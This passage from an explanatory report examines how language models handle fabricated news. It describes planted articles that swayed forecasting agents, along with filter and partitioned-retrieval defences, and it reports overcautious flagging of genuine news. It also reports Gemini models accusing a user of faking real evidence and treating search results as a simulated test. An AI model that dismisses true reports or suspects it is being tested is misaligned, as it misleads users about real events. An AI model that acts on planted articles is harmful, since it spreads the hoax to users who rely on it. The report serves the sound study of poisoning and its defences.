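Changing the prompt helped only one of these models. When the prompt cast it as a fact-checker for entertainment news, DeepSeek dropped 77 of 155 false alarms and still caught about as many fakes. With the same prompt, GPT-5.2 dropped only 3 of 33 false alarms and flagged 7 genuine articles that it had previously accepted. DeepSeek's verdicts were also unstable. When Lai ran the original prompt again, DeepSeek reversed its verdict on 94 of 249 wrongly flagged articles.

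### Making a forecast from the same news

A model may call a passage fabricated when asked whether it is, but raise no doubt about it during another task. Zhang and Stadie gave models the same sets of passages and asked for forecasts, such as how a company's share price would move over the next five days. In the prompt, they warned the models that the evidence might be unreliable and told them to weigh it critically.

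The researchers then had another model label the reasons given for each forecast, and they checked a sample of the labels by hand. When a system searched once and made one forecast, 95% of the forecasts relied on the invented event, and only about 6% included any doubt about whether it had happened.

Adding a fabricated article also reversed 82% of the share-price forecasts that had contradicted it. Running the system again with nothing added reversed 17%. For questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections and sports results, the article reversed 74%, ranging from 51% for sports to 88% for politics.

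Part of this could have been a reaction to any new document, so the researchers put a genuine article in the same position. It changed 22% of the decisions based on share-price forecasts, while a fabricated one changed 64%.

The study also covered two more elaborate systems, which the researchers rebuilt from published descriptions. One was xAI's forecasting system, which averages eight forecasts. Before the planted article, seven of the eight forecasts were for a rise in Disney's shares, and the average was a 1.4% gain. After the system's own search found the report of the invented fine, seven were for a fall, and the average was a 2.4% loss.

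The other system, the AIA Forecaster, has ten agents that search and make forecasts, and a supervising model that reviews them. The supervisor noted the weak sourcing in 29% of the runs with a fabricated article, writing that the event's only source was a single wire report or that other coverage didn't mention it.

These doubts seldom changed the result. The system uses the supervisor's forecast only when the supervisor is highly confident, and otherwise averages the agents' forecasts. The supervisor replaced the average in 10 of 300 runs where the researchers ensured that the agents saw the article. When the agents had to find it themselves, the supervisor did so in 15 of 180 runs, and 11 of those changes moved the forecast towards the fabricated article. The rule makes sense if the supervisor is usually wrong when its confidence is low, but a supervisor that suspects a hoax will often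 be unsure what to forecast, so the rule tends to discard its doubts.

Conflicting evidence didn't make the models more cautious either. In a separate test, the researchers gave them two fabricated articles that pointed in opposite directions. The models mentioned the conflict in 83% of their explanations, but none of the 614 explanations hedged on the direction of the forecast.

The average accuracy of the share-price forecasts doesn't show the harm done by the fabricated articles. It was 48% without the articles and 52% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. About half of the invented events happened to suggest the correct forecast. When they suggested the wrong one, accuracy fell from 50% to 15%.

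### What a filter throws away

Zhang and Stadie built a filter that has the model judge each passage first and removes any it calls fabricated. They used the same question they had asked about single passages. The filter removed 99.7% of the invented articles, and the share of opposing forecasts that switched sides fell from 74% to 23%. About 20% switched even when the model never received the article, so the filter prevented most of the switching that the articles caused.

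But the filter also removed 34% of the genuine passages. This is lower than the 45.7% in the earlier test partly because the filter experiments left out Claude Sonnet 5, the model with the most false alarms. For comparison, the researchers added a fresh genuine article, the kind a forecasting system searches for, and the filter removed it 47% of the time.

The filter removed only 35% of real articles in which the researchers had altered one fact. It removed untouched genuine passages at almost the same rate, so it could barely distinguish the two. The altered articles were less persuasive than wholly invented ones, but they reversed 32% of opposing forecasts with or without the filter.

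The researchers also tested partitioned retrieval, which splits the news archive into eight parts, makes a separate forecast from each part and reports the median. A single fabricated article can affect only one of the eight forecasts, so the system doesn't have to judge whether the article is true. The table compares the two defences on share-price forecasts.

| | Filter | Partitioned retrieval |
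|---|---|---|
| Opposing forecasts reversed by one invented article, without the defence | 74% | 82% |
| The same, with the defence | 23% | 14% |
| Decisions that changed when the defence was on and no fabricated article was present | 27% | 21% |
| Decisions that changed when the undefended system simply ran again | 18% | 9% |

The last two rows show how the defences affected forecasts on days without deception. Beyond the normal variation between runs, the filter accounted for about 9 percentage points of the changed decisions, and partitioned retrieval for about 12. Neither defence measurably reduced accuracy, though the test could have missed a drop of a few points. The filter mostly made forecasts less confident. Of those that were confident without it, only 37% stayed confident and kept the same direction.

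Partitioned retrieval stops single hoaxes because each article reaches only one of the eight forecasts, but this also applies to a true story that appears in only one article. The method reduced the response to a fresh genuine article by about a third.

With both defences on, the system withstood up to four planted articles, but not the largest attack in the study. On days without deception, the defences together changed 29% of decisions, compared with 9% for a re-run, and discarded 39% of the genuine passages. They also needed 48 model calls per forecast instead of one. A chatbot that searches the open web couldn't use this combination, because splitting an archive requires control over it.

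The filter had no search tool, so it had to judge new events from the text alone. Zhang and Stadie didn't test a filter that looks for other coverage. They suggest giving less weight to events with only one source, which would let a supervisor's doubts affect the forecast. They haven't measured how much genuine news this rule would wrongly discount.

### Assistants that denied real events

On 3 January 2026, the US military captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country. The same day, The Boston Globe's *Trump Venezuela updates* (2026) carried Associated Press reports on the operation and its aftermath. But ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," when Wired magazine asked about the capture hours after the raid.

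Wired attributed this to the model's September 2024 knowledge cutoff. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, disputes that explanation. The Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The cutoff explains why the model had no record of the raid, but the more immediate fault was probably that ChatGPT hadn't searched.

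Chatbots don't search for every question, because searching costs money and takes time. An automated system decides when a search is worthwhile, and CJR points out that it can wrongly treat the training data as sufficient. A model whose training data doesn't cover an event may also fail to detect that its information is out of date.

Perplexity also denied the capture, and wrote that any sensational claims the user was seeing "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios rather than factual events". A company spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, the system therefore devoted less computing power to the question and may have relied on old data. The fraud flag seems to have contributed to Perplexity mistaking a real event for misinformation.

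In *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos*, a fact-check for the Australian news agency AAP, Dirga (2026) found AI-generated and manipulated images of the arrest. A chatbot would have been right to flag those images but wrong to conclude that the arrest never happened. Hoaxes are often about real events, so a warning needs to specify which claim or picture is suspect.

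Gemini 3 made a more basic mistake when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it on 17 November 2025, a day before its release. It insisted that the year was 2024. He showed it news articles and pictures from 2025, and according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, the model accused him of making them with AI and listed "dead giveaways" that real Wikipedia entries were fakes. A model can evidently give specific reasons for calling a genuine page fake, so a detailed explanation doesn't guarantee that a warning is correct.

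Search was off during this argument. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's training data ran only through 2024. VOI's *Gemini 3 Surprised Now 2025, This Is The Cause* reports that Gemini admitted its mistake when Karpathy turned on the Google Search tool.

An earlier Gemini model also got the year wrong. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, an April 2025 post on Google's developer forum, a programmer reports that the model attributed the 2025 dates in some files to a faulty computer clock. When he questioned this, it apologised, but then described 3 April 2025 as "only about a year from now".

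Turning on search doesn't always remove the doubt. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a user's account from February 2026, quotes Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning as it used search results. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but wrote in its reasoning that the results suggested "alternate reality or satire". For another question, it decided that the results were "almost certainly simulated" and took the date in the prompt as further evidence that someone was testing it.

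The user found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, so search usually corrected the answer even when the model kept doubting the results. This is a poor defence against hoaxes, because a model that regards all its search results as part of a fictional scenario and answers from them anyway may treat the Ulvexa page just like the vitamin recall. One commenter suggested training models to expect surprising results, like those a person would find after months in a cave without news.

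These cases show that the error happens, but not how often, since people share a chatbot's strange denials far more readily than its correct answers. The faults also differ. ChatGPT apparently failed to search, while Gemini 3 Pro searched but treated the results as doubtful. In the SearchGEO test, Claude had also received genuine search results before it denied that OpenClaw was real.

### How much same-day reports help

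In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how models' verdicts on new events change as evidence arrives. They collected 737 news events from November 2025 and used an AI model to write 4,392 claims about them, which people then checked. About a third of the claims were real, a third fake and a third ambiguous. Models classified each claim using search results that stopped three days before the event, on the day itself, or three days afterwards.

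GPT-5.2, whose training data ended in August 2025, classified 48% of the claims correctly with only the earliest evidence. Its accuracy rose to 76% with evidence from the day itself, but only to 77% with evidence from three more days. For prominent world news like this, a same-day search would therefore provide most of the benefit. Smaller stories may take longer to attract coverage. The researchers hadn't planted any articles among the results, so the test shows how much genuine evidence helps when no hoax competes with it.

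In a second version of the test, the correct answer was "ambiguous" whenever there wasn't enough evidence for a verdict. Three days before the event, this applied to 84% of the claims. GPT-5.2 answered correctly for 81% of all the claims at that stage, and Llama 3.3 70B for 24%. A model that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 84%, so accuracy alone can't show that GPT-5.2 was weighing the evidence. But GPT-5.2 also had the highest macro-F1 of the 18 models, 0.64, which a model can't achieve by giving the same answer every time.

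Llama usually labeled claims real or fake even when it had too little evidence to decide, which Xu and colleagues classify as overconfidence. A parent who asked such a model about the vitamin recall before any reports were available could be told that it was real or that it was fake, when the correct answer would be that there isn't enough evidence yet.

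## Choosing between false alarms and missed hoaxes

In Zhang and Stadie's test, Claude Sonnet 5 caught more fabricated passages than GLM-5.3 Flash but also flagged more than three times as many genuine ones. Claude may be better at telling hoaxes from real news, or it may just have a lower threshold for flagging passages.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study uncertain judgements, separates these two explanations. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* gives an example from fingerprint comparison, in which experts said "different" more often than "same" and novices did the opposite. Counting only the matches that each group found would therefore be unfair to the experts.

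### Discrimination and readiness to flag

The theory assumes that each document arouses some degree of suspicion in the judge, who flags it if the suspicion exceeds a threshold. Hoaxes arouse more suspicion on average, but some genuine documents look worse than some hoaxes, so no threshold avoids every error. In the simplest version, suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both groups. Two numbers then describe the judge:

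d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Discrimination, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and a judge that guesses scores 0. The threshold, c, is 0 if the judge misses hoaxes at the same rate as it flags genuine documents. It is negative for a judge that flags readily and positive for one that flags sparingly.

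The four models together flagged 97.9% of the fabricated passages and 45.7% of the genuine ones:

d′ = 2.03 − (−0.11) = 2.14

c = −½ × (2.03 − 0.11) = −0.96

GLM alone flagged 91.8% and 19.9%:

d′ = 1.39 − (−0.85) = 2.24

c = −½ × (1.39 − 0.85) = −0.27

GLM thus tells fabricated passages from genuine ones about as well as the pooled models do, and differs mainly in how readily it flags a passage. If GLM lowered its threshold to −0.96, the theory predicts that it would flag about 98% of the fabricated passages and 44% of the genuine ones, almost exactly the pooled rates. The comparison is rough because the pooled figures include GLM and average over models with different thresholds, which tends to lower d′.

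The other three models caught 100% of the fabricated passages, so their d′ can't be calculated directly, because z of 100% is infinite. *Search efforts and face recognition* uses a common correction, which adds half a hit to the count and one to the number of trials. With 195 fabricated passages, this turns 100% into 99.7% and gives a d′ of 3.0 for GPT-5.6 and 2.3 for Claude. But a model with a true hit rate of 98.5% would get a perfect score about one time in twenty, and at that rate the two values would be 2.4 and 1.7. Claude clearly flags passages much more readily than GLM, but the test can't show which of them is better at telling fabricated passages from real ones. That would take hoaxes hard enough that every model missed some.

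Bell curves of equal width are also a strong assumption. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) recommends asking judges for a rating on a scale instead of a yes or no. A tester can then calculate the hit rate and the false-alarm rate at every threshold and see how well the judge tells true items from false ones overall.

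When told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, the models picked it out 94% of the time. A judge with a d′ of 2.2 should manage only about 83%. The models may be better at distinguishing real passages from fake ones than their separate verdicts suggest, or comparing passages side by side may help them.

### How often a flag is right

One in five of the passages in that test was fabricated. The same error rates give very different results when hoaxes are rarer.

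| Share of hoaxes | Flags that are right, pooled rates | Flags that are right, GLM | GLM's false alarms per hoax caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 35% | 54% | 0.9 |
| 1 in 10 | 19% | 34% | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 4% | 21 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 217 |

An answer usually draws on several pages, which makes a false alarm even more likely. If GLM judged ten genuine pages and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one of them 89% of the time.

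Nobody seems to have measured the share of hoaxes in ordinary search results, but several studies have counted related kinds of bad page. In *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+ Polarization*, Rönnback, Emmery and colleagues (2025) ran neutral and hostile queries about LGBTIQ+ topics and people in 2024. They counted how many of the first ten results in Britain, France and Germany came from sites that NewsGuard scores below 60 out of 100 for credibility. The average was 0.1 on Bing, 0.3 on Google, 1.9 on Yandex and 2.9 on Mojeek, a small British search engine. A developer's choice of search engine can therefore change the base rate a lot.

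The wording of a query also affects how often unreliable sites appear in the results, at least on some search engines. On Yandex, sites that NewsGuard has flagged for disinformation supplied 2% of the results for neutral queries about LGBTIQ+ topics and 14% for hostile ones. On Google, the figures were 0.1% and 1.4%.

Health searches on TikTok vary even more. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) examined breast cancer searches and found possible misinformation in 54.1% of the relevant results when people who had noticed a symptom searched for alternative medicine. For searches using clinical vocabulary, the share was 6.3% to 7.1%. But one careful-sounding query, "evidence-based breast cancer recovery", returned possible misinformation in 15 of 55 results.

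For *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), Robertson, Williams and colleagues collected Google's results for 1.4 million queries shared on social media. They classified 0.44% to 1.16% of the result pages as low-quality data voids, where unreliable sites dominated the available results.

Chat assistants also cite low-credibility sites more often on some subjects than on others. In the audit by Vykopal and colleagues, these sites accounted for 1.3% of GPT-4o's rated citations on health and 4.6% of those on the war in Ukraine.

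These figures don't measure the hoax rate, because most pages on a low-quality site aren't deliberate fabrications, and a new hoax site usually has no rating. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that about 16% of the sources cited by four AI search engines were AI-generated, but that isn't a hoax rate either, because many of those sources may be accurate.

A hoax rate of 1% or less seems plausible for ordinary questions on Google or Bing. For a question about Ulvexa, the rate could be 100%, because only the deceiver has written about it. A model should therefore flag likely hoaxes more readily when asked about an obscure name than about a well-covered subject.

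Signal detection theory gives the threshold that produces the most correct verdicts. *Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal* uses the formula for a task with two kinds of image, and for hoaxes it becomes:

best c = ln(genuine documents per hoax) / d′

If false alarms and missed hoaxes are equally bad, the best threshold for a judge with a d′ of 2.2 is 0.6 when one document in five is a hoax and 2.1 when one in a hundred is. At 2.1, the judge would catch 16% of hoaxes and flag 0.07% of genuine documents, and about 70% of its flags would be right. All four models had thresholds below zero, so they flagged documents far too readily for either base rate.

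People seem to adjust their threshold for flagging fakes to how common fakes are. In *You shall not pass*, people checking IDs changed how readily they rejected a document when fakes became rarer or more common, while their ability to tell fake IDs from real ones stayed about the same.

### What each mistake costs

The best threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *p* be the probability that a document is a hoax after the model has weighed all the evidence. If the model flags it, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm. If it doesn't, the expected cost is *p* × the cost of a missed hoax. Flagging is better when the first is smaller than the second, which means:

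flag if *p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed hoax)

This assumes that correct decisions do no harm. The table applies the rule to four claims, using invented values for the harm from a false alarm and from a missed hoax. Its last column gives the likelihood ratio the evidence would need if 10% of such pages were hoaxes.

| Claim on the page | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed hoax | Flag above | Likelihood ratio needed |
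|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital trial found Ulvexa safe for children | 1 | 20 | 5% | 0.45 |
| A regulator has recalled a children's vitamin | 20 | 1 | 95% | 180 |
| A minister has resigned | 10 | 10 | 50% | 9 |
| A blogger is the best hot-dog eater in his profession | 4 | 1 | 80% | 36 |

The first two claims are both medical, but they need opposite treatment. If the model wrongly doubts the trial, the parent might ask a pharmacist or buy something else, but if it wrongly doubts the recall, the child may keep taking a contaminated vitamin. A general instruction to be more suspicious of health claims would help with the trial but cause harm with the recall.

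For the minister's resignation, a flag from GLM has a likelihood ratio of 4.6 and would raise the probability of a hoax from 10% to 34%, which is too low for a warning. A lack of other coverage after a full day, with the ratio of 9.5 from the earlier example, would raise the probability from 10% to 51%, which is just high enough.

The model needs strong evidence before it calls the hot-dog page a hoax, even though the stakes are low. A false accusation could hurt an honest blogger, while a user who believes a fake ranking loses almost nothing. The evidence threshold depends only on the ratio of these two harms. Their size affects how much effort the model should put into checking, and few users would want ten extra searches about hot dogs.

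The rule also shows what costs would justify a model's current threshold. With costs included, the formula becomes:

best c = ln(genuine documents per hoax × cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed hoax) / d′

If one document in five is a hoax, GLM's threshold is best only when a missed hoax is about 7 times as bad as a false alarm. If one in a hundred is a hoax, the ratio rises to about 180. With the pooled rates, the two ratios are about 30 and nearly 800. Such ratios could make sense for reports about a dangerous medicine, but hardly for news about a company's earnings.

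The rule depends on how harmful false alarms and missed hoaxes are, which nobody knows. A developer can't ask every parent how much they would mind a false alarm, and the harm may fall on someone outside the conversation, such as the blogger. The rule is still useful for finding settings that no reasonable estimate of these harms would justify.

Adding up harm one document at a time also leaves out how false alarms affect later warnings. If a chatbot often flags real news, users may start to ignore its flags, and then even a correct one won't protect them. This is a reason to count a false alarm as worse than its immediate effect. People who make hoaxes can also test pages against a popular chatbot until one gets through, so a hit rate measured last year may overstate the share of hoaxes it catches today.

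### Responses between silence and a verdict

If the model can only answer "true" or "hoax", the first row of the table leads to the absurd result that it should warn the parent about every page of that kind, even with no sign of a hoax, because the 10% base rate is already above the 5% threshold. But a chatbot can give many other answers. The next table gives invented penalties for five ways of answering a question about the minister when a search has found a single newspaper report.

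| Response | Cost if the report is true | Cost if it is a hoax |
|---|---|---|
| State the resignation as a fact | 0 | 10 |
| Attribute it to the newspaper | 0.5 | 6 |
| Say that the search found only one report | 1 | 3 |
| Decline to answer | 5 | 4 |
| Call the report a hoax | 10 | 0 |

With these costs, the model should state the resignation as a fact if the probability of a hoax is below 11%, and attribute it if the probability is between 11% and 14%. Between 14% and 75%, it should say that it found only one report. It should call the report a hoax only above 75%, up from 50% when it could only flag the report or stay silent. The model now gives a milder response in cases where a definite verdict would often be wrong.

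Attributing a claim to its source does little harm, because the attribution is accurate whether or not the claim is a hoax, but it may not protect the user much. "According to the Child Nutrition Institute" could even make the Ulvexa trial sound more credible. Telling the parent that the search found no other source, and no trace of the institute outside its own site, gives them a reason to doubt the claim.

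Declining to answer is never the best choice here, because it withholds the news if the report is true and gives no specific warning if it is a hoax. Declining makes more sense when even a cautious answer could do serious harm, such as when someone asks how much of an unknown medicine to give a baby.

Searching further changes the probability of a hoax but not the costs of the errors. Suppose GLM has flagged the report, so the probability of a hoax is 34%. The best immediate response, saying that there is only one report, has an expected cost of 1.68. If the model could search again a day after publication, when it would find coverage of 90% of real resignations, the expected cost would fall to 0.83. After 15 minutes, when it would find coverage of only 20%, the expected cost would fall only to 1.66. A chatbot can't hold the story overnight as an editor can, but it can suggest that the user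 check again tomorrow.

Google has tried something similar with banners above its search results. Robertson and colleagues describe three kinds, which warn that the results may be unreliable, match the query poorly, or be changing quickly. About 1% of the queries produced a banner, nearly always for poor matches. In October 2023, only 0.021% of queries produced the banner about unreliable results. The researchers' own classifier later found 29 to 58 times as many low-quality data voids as Google had marked, so Google's threshold seems to have been very high.

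The banner was also inconsistent. When the researchers repeated searches about four hours later, on average 3.2% of the queries that had shown the banner no longer did. It never appeared when a query restricted the results to one site, even a site with a quality score of zero. In August 2024 it stopped appearing altogether, although the quality of the results had hardly changed.

### What warnings do to readers

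A warning is useful only if it makes people's beliefs more accurate. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* with 2,159 Americans and 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw only the headlines, while others also saw fact-checks by either ChatGPT 3.5 or people.

ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called only 3 true and 4 false, and was unsure about 13. Its 90% hit rate and 20% false-alarm rate give a d′ of about 2.1, close to GLM's, although 20 headlines of each kind are too few for a precise figure.

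This wasn't enough to help readers. The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Seeing ChatGPT's verdicts lowered discernment by 4.5 percentage points, a change that could be due to chance. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 points, mostly because people believed more of the true headlines. Much of the benefit of checking may therefore come from confirming true stories, which a system that only issues warnings can't do.

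People's belief in true headlines fell by 12.75 points when ChatGPT labeled them false. Their belief in false headlines rose by 9.12 points when ChatGPT's answers were unsure, perhaps because those answers often began by saying that the story was possible. The rise rests on only two headlines, but it suggests that vague uncertainty can be worse than saying nothing. A milder response probably needs to give the reason for doubt, such as the lack of any other report.

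ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model, and it had no search results in this experiment, so newer systems should make fewer such errors. But readers may be just as likely to believe the errors that remain. *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong* (Horne and Nevo, 2025) describes three experiments with 1,313 people, who relied on warnings on news headlines even when the warnings were incorrect. Horne and Nevo attribute this to experience, because most warnings people normally see come from humans and are correct.

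Accurate warnings help. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) bases its conclusion on 21 experiments with a combined 14,133 people. The labels in these experiments covered a high proportion of the false posts. Models can also catch most fakes, but many models flag a lot of genuine news too, so their warnings may help readers less. Readers may also respond differently to a warning from an AI. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) cites an earlier study in which fact-checkers' labels deterred people from sharing false stories more effectively than an AI's did, but describes the evidence on different sources as mixed.

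A warning can also lower trust in accurate results. In *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2024) showed 1,200 people Covid-19 search results with one of two banners or none. A banner saying that the sources' reputations were unknown lowered trust in accurate results from 2.72 to 2.47 on a five-point scale. The other, Google's banner about quickly changing results, had no measurable effect on trust. The experiment had too few ratings of false results to show whether either banner helped people reject them.

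The harmful banner applied to the whole page, so people could not tell which sources it referred to. Labelling one item avoids this problem, but people may then assume that the unlabelled ones are accurate, as people who saw warnings on some headlines did in an experiment cited by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. A chatbot that warns about one page in an answer could similarly make its other sources look checked. It can reduce this risk by saying which claims it has confirmed elsewhere and which it has not.

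### Suspicion without better judgement

Some training in media literacy may make people more suspicious without making them better judges. The best-known example is *Bad News*, an online game in which players learn the tricks of misinformation by spreading it themselves. Early studies reported that players rated fake headlines as less reliable afterwards, but this alone doesn't show better judgment, because players may also have rated real headlines as less reliable.

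Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game about Covid-19, *Go Viral!*. When the true and fake headlines were comparable, playing made people more likely to call any headline false, true or fake, but no better at telling them apart. They argue that this bias can do more harm than believing a hoax, for example if it leads people to reject sound evidence about vaccines.

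A larger and newer analysis reached the opposite conclusion. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 experiments involving a total of 37,025 people. It found that both games and videos helped people tell misinformation from reliable information without making them more suspicious overall.

*Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) continues the dispute by following up a study of 1,002 people in India in which the game had appeared to improve discrimination. Everyone in that study saw one set of headlines before playing and another afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. The follow-up swapped the sets for about half of its 150 participants and found no significant change in discrimination or in readiness to call headlines false. It could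 have missed a small improvement, and it tested only one game, whereas the larger analysis also covered videos.

Prompts that tell models to be sceptical need the same test. The verification prompt from *Trust, but Don't Verify* made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less trusting in general. A developer who had tried the prompt only on impossible statistics would have mistaken this for better judgement.
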